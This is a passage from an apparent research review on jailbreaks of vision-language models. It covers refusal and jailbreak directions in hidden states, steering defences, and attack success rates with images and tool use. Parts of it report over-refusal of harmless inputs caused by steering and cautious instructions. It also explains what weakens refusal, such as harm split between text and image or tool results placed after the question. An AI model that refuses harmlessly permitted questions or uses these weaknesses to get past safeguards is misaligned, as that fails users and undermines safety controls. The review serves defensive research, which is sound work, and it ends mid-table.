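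One experiment kept the harmful text fixed and added noise to the accompanying HADES pictures at four strengths, up to pure noise. Clearer pictures produced a larger jailbreak-related shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B and a higher attack success rate, as did pictures that matched the text more closely. Liu and colleagues had found that noise made little difference, but their pictures were harmless to begin with. An image therefore seems to have some effect just by being present, and a further effect if its content is harmful.

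The noise result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the ShiftDC account, since a clearer picture of a harmful activity should make the request look more harmful. Another possible explanation is that a clear picture helps the model write a specific answer, which judges are more likely to call unsafe than a vague one.

JRS-Rem, a defence based on this analysis, subtracts s·d from the last token's state when the model begins its reply if the cosine is above 0.2. The table shows the ASR, in per cent, before and after this correction, for openly harmful text with a generated picture and displayed words. A reply counted as a jailbreak if at least two of three methods (a list of refusal phrases and two safety classifiers) classified it as one.

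| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 → 12.4 | 81.4 → 11.7 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 → 2.1 | 73.1 → 5.1 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 → 6.1 | 73.1 → 5.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9 → 2.8 | 20.6 → 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 → 2.0 | 17.4 → 4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4 → 0.9 | 6.0 → 2.9 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting an equally large component along a random direction left the ASR on HADES at 84.2%, so the choice of direction matters. When Wei and colleagues instead added the jailbreak direction to the model's states for harmful inputs it had refused, 67.7% to 80.1% of those inputs became jailbreaks, depending on the strength. Adding a random direction of the same size converted at most 1.6%. The jailbreak direction therefore affects whether the model refuses, whatever it represents.

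### Can either result refute the other?

The two studies put the harm in different places and compare the image prompt with different things.

| | ShiftDC | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm is in the main analysis | in the picture | in the text, often in the picture too |
| The image prompt is compared with | the same text plus a caption | the same text alone |

Zou and colleagues tested no prompts that state the harm plainly in the text, so their probe results cannot show that a model overlooks such harm. Wei and colleagues' near-perfect probes likewise cannot show that a model recognises harm that only the picture reveals. Wei and colleagues also took their harmless and harmful prompts from different datasets, which may inflate the separation between them, as it may have done for HiddenDetect. The contrast between refused and answered prompts is less vulnerable to this problem.

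The probe results may not show that the model "recognises" harm in a way that affects its refusals. Wei and colleagues trained their probes on image inputs, so the probes could learn whichever boundary best separated harmful from harmless inputs. The model's own later layers cannot adjust in this way. If an image moves all harmful inputs some way toward the harmless side, a new probe may still separate the two classes perfectly, while the layers that produce refusals, which were trained mostly on text, respond as if the requests were milder. Both accounts would then be partly right, because the information about harm would be present in the hidden state but would not have its usual effect.

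The defence results also don't settle whether the model misses the harm or notices it and answers anyway. In Wei and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC lowered the ASR on openly harmful HADES prompts only from 84.9% to 72.9%, which suggests that apparent harmlessness was not the main problem. In ShareGPT4V-7B, though, it lowered the ASR on the same prompts from 71.7% to 26.5%. JRS-Rem also did better than ShiftDC on prompts with the harm only in the picture, with an ASR of 19.1% against 38.3% on MM-SafetyBench for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But JRS-Rem's direction comes from the difference between refusing and answering, and moving states back toward refusal should lower the ASR in either case.

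A more decisive experiment would measure both projections on the same prompts, with the harm in the text for some and in the image for others. If the image lowers the projection on the harmful-request direction and refusals fall with it, that would favour Zou and colleagues' account. If that projection doesn't change while the state moves from refused to jailbroken, that would favour Wei and colleagues' account. Zhao and colleagues found that text models represent harm and refusal separately, which makes the second outcome possible but doesn't show that it occurs in any particular image attack.

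### Harm divided between text and image

In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled content more tightly than either study. They converted each of 520 harmful text instructions into other formats without generating any pictures. The image version shows the instruction as black text on a white background. The mixed version splits the instruction between text and image. For example, the text asks how to make the thing in the image, and the image shows only the word "bomb". They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts text, images, audio and video.

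The model refused more than 90% of the instructions when each was in a single format, including those shown entirely as an image. It refused only about 75% when the instruction was split across two formats and it had to combine them to find the harm. An image alone therefore did not weaken refusal much in this model, unlike the blank images in LLaVA-1.5.

Wang and colleagues then computed a "refusal vector" for each format by subtracting the average state of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. This vector is a harmful-request direction in this report's terms. For text paired with an image, audio or video, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.86 with the text-only vector and was 0.45 to 0.72 times as long. They attribute 88.3% of the variation in signal strength to the change in length and 9.8% to the change in direction.

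The length of such a vector is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, so a shorter vector means the two groups lie closer together. The ShiftDC account predicts this for harm that the text alone doesn't reveal. The signal also faded partway through the model. On a scale where the average harmless text is 0 and the average harmful text is 1, mixed inputs rose to about 0.95 at layer 12, fell sharply, and recovered only to about 0.7. This pattern suggests that the model detected something harmful and then lost part of the signal. However, the harmful averages include both refused and answered prompts, so the experiment cannot separate weaker detection of harm from a weaker tendency to refuse.

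### How far the findings extend to newer models

Most of the evidence on how images shift a model's safety representations comes from older models, mainly LLaVA-1.5. Wei and colleagues tested their defence on three generations of Qwen models, but their plots of the three states come from older models.

The difference matters for the image-tool study because its internal measurements come from Qwen3-VL-8B. Openly harmful HADES prompts with images rarely succeeded against that model even without a defence, so the JRS-Rem results provide little evidence about how images affect its refusals. Prompts that hide the harm in the picture would be a better test, and the Qwen2.5-Omni results suggest that such prompts can still weaken refusal in more recent models.

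## What happens when a safety direction is strengthened or weakened?

Researchers strengthen a refusal direction to make a model safer, and weaken it to test whether refusals depend on it. The main difficulty is that increasing refusals of harmful requests often increases refusals of harmless ones too.

### Adding, removing and gating

The simplest intervention adds a fixed multiple of a direction to the hidden state:

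h′ = h + αu,

where u has length 1 and α is the strength. Every input's projection rises by α, wherever it started, or falls if α is negative.

A second intervention removes the component along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

Removing the component along a direction sets every input's projection to zero, so inputs with large projections change the most. Arditi and colleagues used this method in their erasure tests, while ShiftDC and JRS-Rem remove only the part that an image contributes. The formula that D'Incà and colleagues tried first, h′ = h + α(h · u)u, multiplies the component along u by 1 + α, so setting α to −1 removes the component and setting it to −2 reverses its sign.

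In the earlier example with u = (0.6, 0.8), the average refused request was (4, 5) and the average answered request was (1, 1). Removing the component along u turns both averages into (0.16, −0.12). They become equal because u points along the difference between the original averages, as any difference-in-means direction does. Individual requests may still differ in other ways.

A third option is to steer only some inputs:

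h′ = h + g(h)αu,

where the gate g(h) is close to 1 for inputs that the model should refuse and close to 0 for the rest. The gate in MARS is either fully open or fully shut, but a gate can also open partway.

### Layer, token position and strength

A vector added at an early layer passes through many later layers that can build on it or weaken it, while one added near the end passes through only a few. The choice of tokens also matters, because a change to the last input token directly affects the start of the reply, whereas a change to the image tokens has to reach the reply through attention. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* steers the last input token and then every token the model generates, so the steering continues throughout the reply.

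Strengths from different papers are rarely comparable. If the direction is a unit vector, α = 1 moves the state by one unit, which may be tiny. Some researchers instead use the raw difference in means, so α = 1 moves the state by the full distance between the two averages, which is five units in the example above.

### Why strong steering causes over-refusal

If a model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 4.5, it will answer both a harmful request with a projection of 3.6 and a harmless one with 3.8. Adding u once raises the projections to 4.6 and 4.8, so the model refuses both. No value of α makes it refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one, because adding a constant leaves the order of the projections unchanged. Real models have no such sharp threshold, but they have the same problem. Simple addition can trade missed harms against needless refusals, but doing better requires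 other information about the input.

Very strong steering can also make the text incoherent. Each layer rescales the state to a standard size before processing it. If steering adds a vector of length 300 at right angles to a state of length 100, the sum has a length of about 316, and rescaling leaves the original state with less than a third of its former weight. Later layers then receive little information about the request or the words written so far. A test that searches for refusal phrases would count this incoherent text as an answer, so a fall in refusals at high strength is weak evidence that the model is complying unless someone also reads the replies.

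### CR-VLM: learning when to steer

CR-VLM, the method introduced in *Steering to Say No*, uses a learned gate to make a model refuse questions outside a chosen scope. The tests define the scope by school subject rather than by harm. In one test, the model should answer biology questions and refuse the others.

The researchers append a refusal such as "Sorry," to each out-of-scope question, then find the direction by subtracting the average state without the refusal from the average state with it. The method works even for models that seldom refuse, because it supplies the refusal. But the direction may partly represent the word "Sorry" instead of a decision to refuse, so it is weak evidence about how models ordinarily produce refusals.

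A small network reads the hidden state h and computes an update Δ(h) and a gate value p(h) between 0 and 1:

h′ = h + αp(h)Δ(h).

The researchers train it on 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope questions. The training objective favours moving out-of-scope states along the refusal vector and leaving in-scope states unchanged. Another term pushes the average updates for the two groups toward being perpendicular to each other.

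*Steering to Say No* reports results for four models and six subject settings. Human raters found that the models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of out-of-scope questions. They refused at most 0.5% of in-scope questions on ScienceQA and at most 10.5% on MMMU. Stating the restriction in the prompt had almost no effect on ScienceQA, where the models refused at most 2.5% of out-of-scope questions.

When the researchers dropped the right-angle term in LLaVA-1.5-7B, refusals of in-scope questions rose from at most 9.5% to between 80.5% and 100%, while refusals of out-of-scope questions changed by less than five percentage points. The researchers conclude that the network had learned one shift for all inputs. The term's large effect is surprising because the training objective already penalises any change to in-scope states. The term that ties the update to the image had a smaller effect, raising the cosine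 similarity with an image-only reference from −0.02 to 0.02 for biology and from 0.20 to 0.25 for mathematics.

School subjects are also easier to tell apart than harmful and harmless requests, which can share a topic and most of their wording. The low over-refusal rates may therefore not carry over to safety.

### Null-space projection: leaving harmless states alone

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, replace the gate with a constraint on the update itself. Their method, NullSteer, collects hidden states from benign prompts with images and looks for directions along which these states have almost no component. Such directions make up the null space. The steering formula is

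h′ = h + λMPh,

where λ is the strength. The matrix P keeps only the part of h that lies in the null space, and the matrix M turns that part into a push toward refusal. The researchers fit M on harmful prompts, using states recorded while the model refuses as the target.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and every benign state in the sample has the form (x, 0). Then P keeps only the second number. The benign state (4, 0) gives Ph = (0, 0) and doesn't change. A harmful state (4, 2) gives (0, 2), which M converts into a push. A benign state unlike those in the sample, such as (4, 0.1), gets a push one-twentieth as large.

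The guarantee for benign inputs is weaker in practice than in this example. Zhu and colleagues assume many more benign samples than there are numbers in a state. Together, that many samples will normally have at least a small component in every direction, which leaves no exact null space. The method therefore also accepts directions where the benign component is close to zero. Conversely, a harmful input gets no push if its state lies entirely within the directions that the benign states occupy.

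The published objective also contains a puzzling term, which uses vectors that record how the state changes when the researchers mask the most influential parts of an adversarial image. Zhu and colleagues say the term suppresses these harmful directions, but as written it rewards updates that match them.

The table compares NullSteer with ASTRA, an earlier steering defence, on images whose pixels an algorithm had altered to provoke harmful answers. It shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. The "limit" is how far the algorithm could change each pixel, as a fraction of the full brightness range.

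| Model | Limit | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | none | 9.09 | 7.32 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32/255 | 5.00 | 4.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32/255 | 10.91 | 8.75 |

ECSO, a defence that converts unsafe images into text, had an ASR of 37.27% in the MiniGPT-4 test, so steering helped a great deal. The advantage over ASTRA is small, though, since a gap of two points amounts to about two of the 110 jailbreak prompts in the test set. Zhu and colleagues also report that NullSteer performed comparably to the original model on general benchmarks.

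### Steering the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B

The methods described so far steer the language model. In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026) instead steered the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller relative of the model in the image-tool study. They computed a harmful-request direction by subtracting the average state for safe inputs from the average for unsafe ones. They applied the multiplying formula to all the image tokens in two groups of encoder layers. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of unsafe inputs rejected, then the percentage of safe inputs rejected.

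| α | Projection multiplied by | Layers 7–10 | Layers 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3 | 96 / 88 | 84 / 20 |
| −2 | −1 | 82 / 30 | 82 / 26 |
| 0 (no steering) | 1 | 84 / 32 | 84 / 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 84 / 24 | 82 / 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 94 / 60 | 82 / 32 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 / 44 | 84 / 38 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 / 8 | 80 / 66 |

With steering, the highest rejection rate for unsafe inputs was 96%, up from 84% without it. But the model then also rejected 88% of safe inputs, up from 32%, so it almost stopped distinguishing between the two.

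Karamat and colleagues describe the early layers as allowing strong control in both directions, since rejections of unsafe inputs ranged from 6% to 96%. But rejections didn't rise steadily with α, as they should if a larger projection meant "more harmful". They rose at α = 1, collapsed at α = 4, and were highest after a large change with the opposite sign. Reversing the sign of every projection (α = −2) had almost no effect. Large changes in either direction may simply disrupt the encoder's description of the picture, and the steering table doesn't include a random direction that could test this.

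A second experiment gives some support to this suspicion. Karamat and colleagues multiplied whole hidden states by a constant, which favours no particular direction. Shrinking the states in layers 7–10 by 15% made the model reject all the unsafe inputs, 99% of the safe ones from the same benchmark and 100% of a set of ordinary captioned photographs. The unmodified model rejected none of those photographs. Accuracy on MMLU stayed the same, but MMLU is text-only, so it can't measure damage to an image encoder.

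The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Every percentage is even, which suggests 50 inputs per group, so a two-point difference could come from a single input. The unmodified model also rejected 84% of unsafe inputs in the steering experiment but only 72% in the scaling experiment, a gap as large as the best gain from steering.

The projections of safe and unsafe inputs had little overlap in layer 20, but steering in layers 18–20 barely changed how often the model rejected unsafe inputs. A direction can therefore separate two groups well without giving much control over the model's behaviour. The choice of tokens also mattered, as steering only the encoder's summary token and the first ten patches had almost no effect, even in the early layers.

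### A cautious instruction and the refusals it causes

Steering can also test why a model declines harmless questions. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three VLMs the same questions about the same images under two instructions. The first was just to answer. The second was to be safe and cautious, and to say that it could not determine the answer unless the evidence was clearly visible. They drew 2,000 image-question pairs each from the tests VQA-v2, GQA and POPE.

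With the cautious instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate rose from 0% to 32%, 28% and 56% on the three tests. The paper's abstention-rate table labels these figures "%" but prints them as 0.32, 0.28 and 0.56. They must be fractions, because a later table lists them with the shares of correct and incorrect answers, and each row adds up to about 1.

Gupta and Chakraborty computed a refusal direction from the cautious condition alone. They took the model's average state at the first generated token for questions where it abstained and subtracted the average for questions it answered. They then measured how far each question's projection onto this direction moved between the two instructions. In Qwen3-VL, the projections for questions that the model stopped answering moved toward refusal from the middle layers onward, while those for questions it kept answering changed less. This difference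 was weaker in LLaVA-1.6 and nearly absent in Phi-3-Vision.

The paired design rules out differences in the images or questions as the cause of the shift. But the questions the model abstained on define one end of the direction, so they would tend to score high on it anyway. Because the first token begins the reply, part of the direction may also reflect the reply's wording.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Gupta and Chakraborty subtracted it from the hidden states. They call this projecting the direction away, but their formula subtracts the same vector from every state. At their usual strength of 1, this moves the average abstained state exactly to the average answered one. The vector came from VQA-v2, so the other two tests measure how well it transfers. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-VL under the cautious instruction, before and after the subtraction.

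| Test | Correct | Abstained | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |

Adding the vector instead raised abstention to 45%, 39% and 65%. Changes at later layers had larger effects than changes at earlier ones. This doesn't contradict the Qwen3-VL-4B results, which concerned layers of the image encoder.

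Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the model still has the visual evidence when it abstains, and that refusal-related activity stops it from giving the answer. The VQA-v2 results fit this well, since correct answers rose by 18 points and incorrect ones by only 5. But on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, correct answers rose by 27 points and incorrect ones by 30. This fits the conclusion badly, because guessing would do at least as well. In Phi-3-Vision, however, the subtraction raised correct POPE answers from 55% to 85% and lowered incorrect ones from 9% to 5%.

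The other evidence is that blurring the pictures lowered the score of the first token even when the model abstained, so the picture was still influencing the output. But in those cases the first token is part of the abstention, so the result shows that the abstention depended on the picture. That could be true even if the model could not have given the correct answer.

### What good controls look like

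Gupta and Chakraborty compared adding the vector with subtracting it, but not with adding a random vector. Arbitrary directions can also change whether a model refuses, so researchers need random controls before they can attribute a steering result to what the direction represents.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* includes this comparison. Its refusal direction is unrelated to harm because it comes from harmless but unanswerable questions. The researchers matched the refused and answered questions by category before subtracting the averages. They estimated the direction on 5,000 questions, chose the layer and strength on another 250, and tested on 900 questions about images not used in the earlier steps.

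Adding the direction under seven prompt conditions in each of three models raised refusals in all 21 cases, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 20 of them. Asking the model to refuse when evidence was lacking had a larger effect, of 19.4 to 45.2 points.

The researchers compared these results with those from a random vector and a shuffled-label vector of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. They shuffled labels only within each question category. The shuffled-label vector is arguably the stricter control because it comes from real hidden states, whereas a random vector may point mostly in directions the model hardly uses. The table shows the change in refusals, in percentage points, first without an added instruction and then with an instruction to refuse when evidence is lacking. The control figures were calculated by subtraction,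 using the published differences.

| Model | Layer | α | Real direction | Random | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 16 | 6 | +8.0 / +8.3 | −0.1 / −3.6 | −1.6 / −1.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 9 | 8 | +4.4 / +3.9 | −2.0 / −1.9 | −0.5 / −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18 | 8 | +5.2 / +9.7 | −0.8 / −1.9 | 0.0 / −0.7 |

Neither control raised refusals, and all 12 differences between the real direction and a control had confidence intervals that excluded zero. But the researchers made only one vector of each type per model and tested them under two of the seven conditions. It would take many random vectors to show how widely their effects vary.

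The researchers also checked whether steering made the models refuse everything. Each model received 704 requests to describe a picture and refused none of them, with or without steering. On 650 MMMU questions, accuracy changed by less than half a point. Describing pictures is an easy test, however, and it also failed to reveal the damage that MARS did to Qwen3.5. A harder test would pair each unanswerable question with a similar one that can be answered from the picture, but the researchers acknowledge that they had no such pairs.

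They also had a language model classify the reason given for each refusal. When steering changed an answer to a refusal, the refusal cited missing evidence in 42.6% to 81.6% of cases. Most of the other refusals gave no clear reason. Steering also changed refusals to answers on 2.0% to 4.9% of all the questions, so even a direction that passes these controls doesn't affect every question in the same way.

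The researchers make a causal claim only about the intervention they tested. They don't conclude that the unmodified model relies on this direction to decide whether a picture contains enough evidence.

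## Are models harder to jailbreak after using an image tool?

Tian and colleagues tested seven models, and all of them gave fewer unsafe answers to harmful questions if they had first used an image tool on something else. They call this earlier exchange, in which the model requests an image operation and gets a picture back, an image-tool interaction. Other researchers have found that models refuse less often when they use tools on the harmful request itself, so it matters when in the conversation the model calls the tool.

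### One trial, step by step

A trial begins with a harmless visual puzzle from CoMT, a benchmark whose tasks require intermediate work on an image. The model writes a structured request for an image operation, such as outlining the objects in a scene. Visual Sketchpad, a framework that gives models drawing and vision tools, carries out the request and returns the resulting picture. The researchers then send an unrelated harmful question with its own image, and a judge rates only the answer to that question.

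In the paper's notation, the final answer is

y = f(π ⊕ q),

where f is the model, q is the harmful question with its image, π is everything that comes before it, and ⊕ joins the two. When the model answers directly, π is empty. After an image-tool interaction, π = (b, a, T(a)), where b is the harmless task, a is the model's request and T(a) is the returned picture. Since q is the same in every condition, any systematic difference between the answers must come from π.

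The harmful questions come from MM-SafetyBench, which has 1,680 questions in 13 categories. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) extracted an unsafe key phrase from each question and made three images from it: a picture generated by Stable Diffusion, the phrase in black on a white background, and the two combined. This gives 5,040 question-image pairs. Tian and colleagues sampled about 12% of the questions in each category, 202 in all, and used the same ones for every model and condition.

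### Results in seven models

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, with and without the earlier image-tool interaction. The relative reduction is the drop in ASR divided by the direct ASR.

| Model | Direct answer | After the image tool | Fall in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2 | 22.3 | 11.9 | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6 | 28.2 | 14.4 | 34% |
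| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1 | 23.8 | 12.3 | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0 | 21.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1 | 23.3 | 18.8 | 45% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6 | 34.7 | 6.9 | 17% |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0 | 39.1 | 14.9 | 28% |

For Qwen3-VL-235B, the judge rated 73 of the 202 answers unsafe without the tool and 48 with it. Across these seven models, the number of unsafe answers fell by an average of about 35%, slightly more than the "around 30%" that Tian and colleagues give in their summary. The effect doesn't obviously depend on model size, since the three Qwen models differ greatly in size but have almost the same relative reduction. After the tool call, every model still gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the questions.

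### Five identical runs, five different rates

Tian and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B five times with the image tool, using the same prompts, questions and judge. The ASR was 17.3%, 17.8%, 21.8%, 24.8% and 19.8%, or between 35 and 50 unsafe answers per run. They attribute the variation to rounding errors in the model's low-precision arithmetic, which can vary with the order of the graphics processor's calculations. These tiny errors can change the outcome when the model is close to the line between refusing and answering.

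All five rates are well below the 34.2% for direct answers, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result in this model. The other entries in the table are harder to judge because each comes from a single run. The five runs have a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If every model and condition varied this much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points (3.0 × √2). The fall in Qwen3-VL-235B would then be nearly three standard deviations, but the fall in Llama-4-Scout would be only 1.6. The Llama-4-Scout fall is also smaller than the 7.4-point gap between the highest and lowest of the five runs.

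Tian and colleagues therefore do not claim that any single entry is statistically significant. They argue that the ranking of conditions is reliable because the gaps are roughly 10 to 25 points, although the gap for Llama-4-Scout is smaller. The agreement between models is better evidence than any one entry. If each model were equally likely to go up or down, all seven would go down by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the models are independent, which is generous because they answered the same questions and several belong to the same family.

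### Is any earlier turn enough?

Using the image tool adds several things to the conversation at once, including a completed exchange, text about a tool and at least one more picture. The study's controls remove or replace some of these.

One control starts with a text-only exchange that imitates a tool exchange but returns no picture. The normal version of this control uses a harmless topic, while the harmful version uses a harmful one to test whether an earlier refusal or warning makes the model more careful later. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

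| Model | Direct answer | Normal text turn | Harmful text turn | After the image tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2 | 33.2 | 36.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6 | 38.1 | 39.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1 | 38.1 | 35.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1 | 43.1 | 48.5 | 23.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6 | 44.1 | 44.6 | 34.7 |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0 | 51.0 | 46.5 | 39.1 |

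The average ASR over the seven models is 42.2% for direct answers, 41.7% after a normal text turn and 42.6% after a harmful one, so a previous text turn barely changes it. Pixtral-Large is a partial exception, because the harmful text turn lowered its ASR by 7.5 points, half as much as the image tool did.

Tian and colleagues reran the direct condition for Gemma-3-27B after a failure at the company hosting the model. They left the text-only runs of an eighth model, Llama-4-Maverick, out of the table because it repeatedly returned faulty outputs that the judge rated entirely safe. A model's ASR can therefore fall because the model has stopped working properly.

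### Is an earlier picture enough?

Another control puts a picture before the harmful question without using a tool. Qwen3-VL-235B cannot generate images, so the researchers inserted pictures from Stable Diffusion to imitate a model that can. The ASR was 38.1% after a neutral picture and 35.6% after a harmful one, compared with 36.1% for direct answers. With an edited image it was 32.6%, but this small drop could be run-to-run variation. On these figures, an extra picture alone does not reproduce the effect.

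However, the normal and harmful text turns in the same model also have ASRs of exactly 38.1% and 35.6%. This may be a coincidence, since the ASR can only move in steps of half a point. Or the same set of runs may appear under both labels, in which case one of the two controls is missing for this model.

The researchers also tested EMU-3, a model that generates images itself. Its ASR rose from 72.4% to 79.2% after a neutral picture and to 83.9% after a harmful one. As with Qwen, an earlier picture didn't make the model safer. EMU-3 does not support the image tool, so the effect of a tool call on it is unknown.

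### Does it matter what the tool returns?

The returned picture might make the model more careful by showing something harmless and useful. To test this in Qwen3-VL-235B, Tian and colleagues kept the tool exchange but replaced the returned picture with one of their choice, r′, so that π became (b, a, r′).

| What the tool returns | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Its real output | 23.8 |
| A benign picture | 24.8 |
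| White or noise | 25.7 |
| An unsafe-looking picture | 26.2 |
| No tool exchange | 36.1 |

The highest and lowest rates with a tool exchange differ by five answers out of 202, well within the variation between identical runs. A white or noise image is the most informative replacement because it leaves the model almost nothing to see, and most of the reduction remains with it. The picture's content therefore cannot explain most of the effect in this model. This test cannot show whether the presence of a picture matters, because every version returned one.

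### What the controls leave untested

None of the controls clearly includes both a completed earlier turn and an extra picture without a tool call. The text-only turn has no returned picture, and the inserted picture comes without tool-based work on an image. Perhaps a model becomes safer after any completed visual task, whether or not it used a tool. A researcher could test this by having the model solve the same puzzle without the tool, inserting the same second picture, and matching the length of the text. If the ASR still fell, the tool would not be the cause.

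The length of the conversation is another possible cause, because Tian and colleagues did not vary it separately. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added filler text to harmful tasks for text-based agents. With 200,000 tokens of random filler after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. These contexts are probably far longer than one puzzle and a tool call, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of any length effect in the image-tool study. But they show that extra text can raise or lower refusal rates, depending on the model.

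GPT-4.1-nano also became much worse at harmless tasks as the filler got longer, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the new refusals. The image-tool study reports the ASR without a separate refusal rate, so a similar doubt applies to its result. A model that has just solved visual puzzles might describe the next picture instead of answering the question about it, which would lower the ASR even though the model hadn't refused.

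The study also did not test harmless questions after the tool call, so it cannot show whether over-refusal rose as the ASR fell. Researchers could check this with *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which uses images containing both harmful written instructions, such as how to make a bomb, and harmless ones, such as how to make a cake. A useful safety effect would reduce unsafe answers to the harmful instructions without increasing refusals of the harmless ones.

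### Two-fifths of the questions are in contested categories

MM-SafetyBench includes questions where it isn't obvious that a good model should refuse. Of the 202 questions in the sample, 85 (42%) are about political lobbying (18), legal opinions (16), financial advice (20), health consultation (13) or government decisions (18). An answer about a tax problem or a medical symptom may be acceptable if it is accurate and recommends seeing a professional.

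Other researchers treat these five categories differently from the rest. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), which introduced the ECSO defence, notes that the five have their own judging criteria and that some models fail them even when the question is only text. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) builds a newer benchmark from the other eight categories, which include fraud, malware and physical harm.

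Tian and colleagues do not report the ASR for each category. The tool reduced the number of unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-235B by 25, and in principle all 25 could be among the 85 contested questions. In that case, the tool might have led the model to add a disclaimer to its financial advice, which is a much smaller gain than refusing to help with fraud. This is harder to rule out because the study used only one judge, and verdicts on borderline answers are the most likely to change with the judge.

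### When models use tools on the harmful request itself

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of this experiment. The most similar-sounding result is in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, where Xu, He and colleagues (2026) raised the safety score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 53.2 to 86.3 by training it to work through "virtual tools". These tools are reasoning steps written in text, and no program returns an image. Because the gain came from training, it also doesn't show what an ordinary tool call does to an unmodified model.

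Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues found the opposite effect in a much larger experiment (*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, 2026). They gave 11 models harmful questions with images, both without tools and with four tools: zooming, labelling the contents of an image, reading text in it, and running code. The models could use the tools any number of times before answering. On all three benchmarks, every model gave unsafe answers more often with tools than without them, with an average increase of 5.7 percentage points.

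Takehi and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-235B on all 1,680 MM-SafetyBench questions with the combined type of image, and its failure rate rose from 28.7% to 34.1%. They call this measure the refusal failure rate, but it is close to the ASR because their judge counts an answer with an appropriate warning as safe. Human raters agreed with the judge on 97 of 100 responses.

Takehi and colleagues also compared the outcomes question by question. On MM-SafetyBench, Qwen3-VL passed 179 questions only without tools and 119 only with them. If tools made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. But the net change of 60 questions is 3.6 percentage points, while the change in the main results is 5.4. On another benchmark, VLSBench, the paired counts imply a rise of 4.5 points, compared with 16 in the main results.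 The direction of the effect is the same either way, but its size is uncertain.

In both studies, the contents of the returned image made little difference to the failure rate, even though tool use raised the rate in one and lowered it in the other. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the average failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool.

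The position of the harmful question may explain part of the disagreement. In the image-tool study, the question comes immediately before the answer. In the experiment by Takehi and colleagues, the tool results come between the question and the answer. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful intent becomes less prominent as these results accumulate. Failures were more common after more tool calls, but this is weak evidence because a model that is more likely to help with the request will also call more tools. They also repeated the question and image just before the final answer, which reduced the failure rate by 7.6%. This procedure also discarded the model's first answer and prevented further tool calls, so the reminder was not the only change.

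If this explanation is right, a harmful question that comes last should be as prominent as one asked directly. That would explain why an earlier tool call doesn't raise the ASR, but not why the ASR falls below its level for direct questions.

Studies of text-based agents mostly measure what a model does rather than what it writes. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models harmful requests together with tools that could carry them out. Refusals fell in all eight once the tools were visible, even though the models had instructions to reply in prose, and fell further when they had instructions to act. The refusal rate went from 97% to 74% and then to 54% in Qwen3-8B, and from 94% to 85% and then to 78% in Gemma-4-12B. However, the researchers used a judge for the conversations without tools and counted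 tool calls in the other conditions, so the measurement changed along with the set-up.

Other papers report similar results. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they sometimes made an unsafe tool call for a request they had refused in chat, in the worst case for 66% of the refused requests. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rule-breaking actions rose from 0% without tools to as much as 85% with them. Part of that rise is probably because a model without tools has little opportunity to take a forbidden action.

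| Study | What the model uses the tools for | What counts as a failure | Failures with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | a harmless task before the harmful question | an unsafe final answer | fewer |
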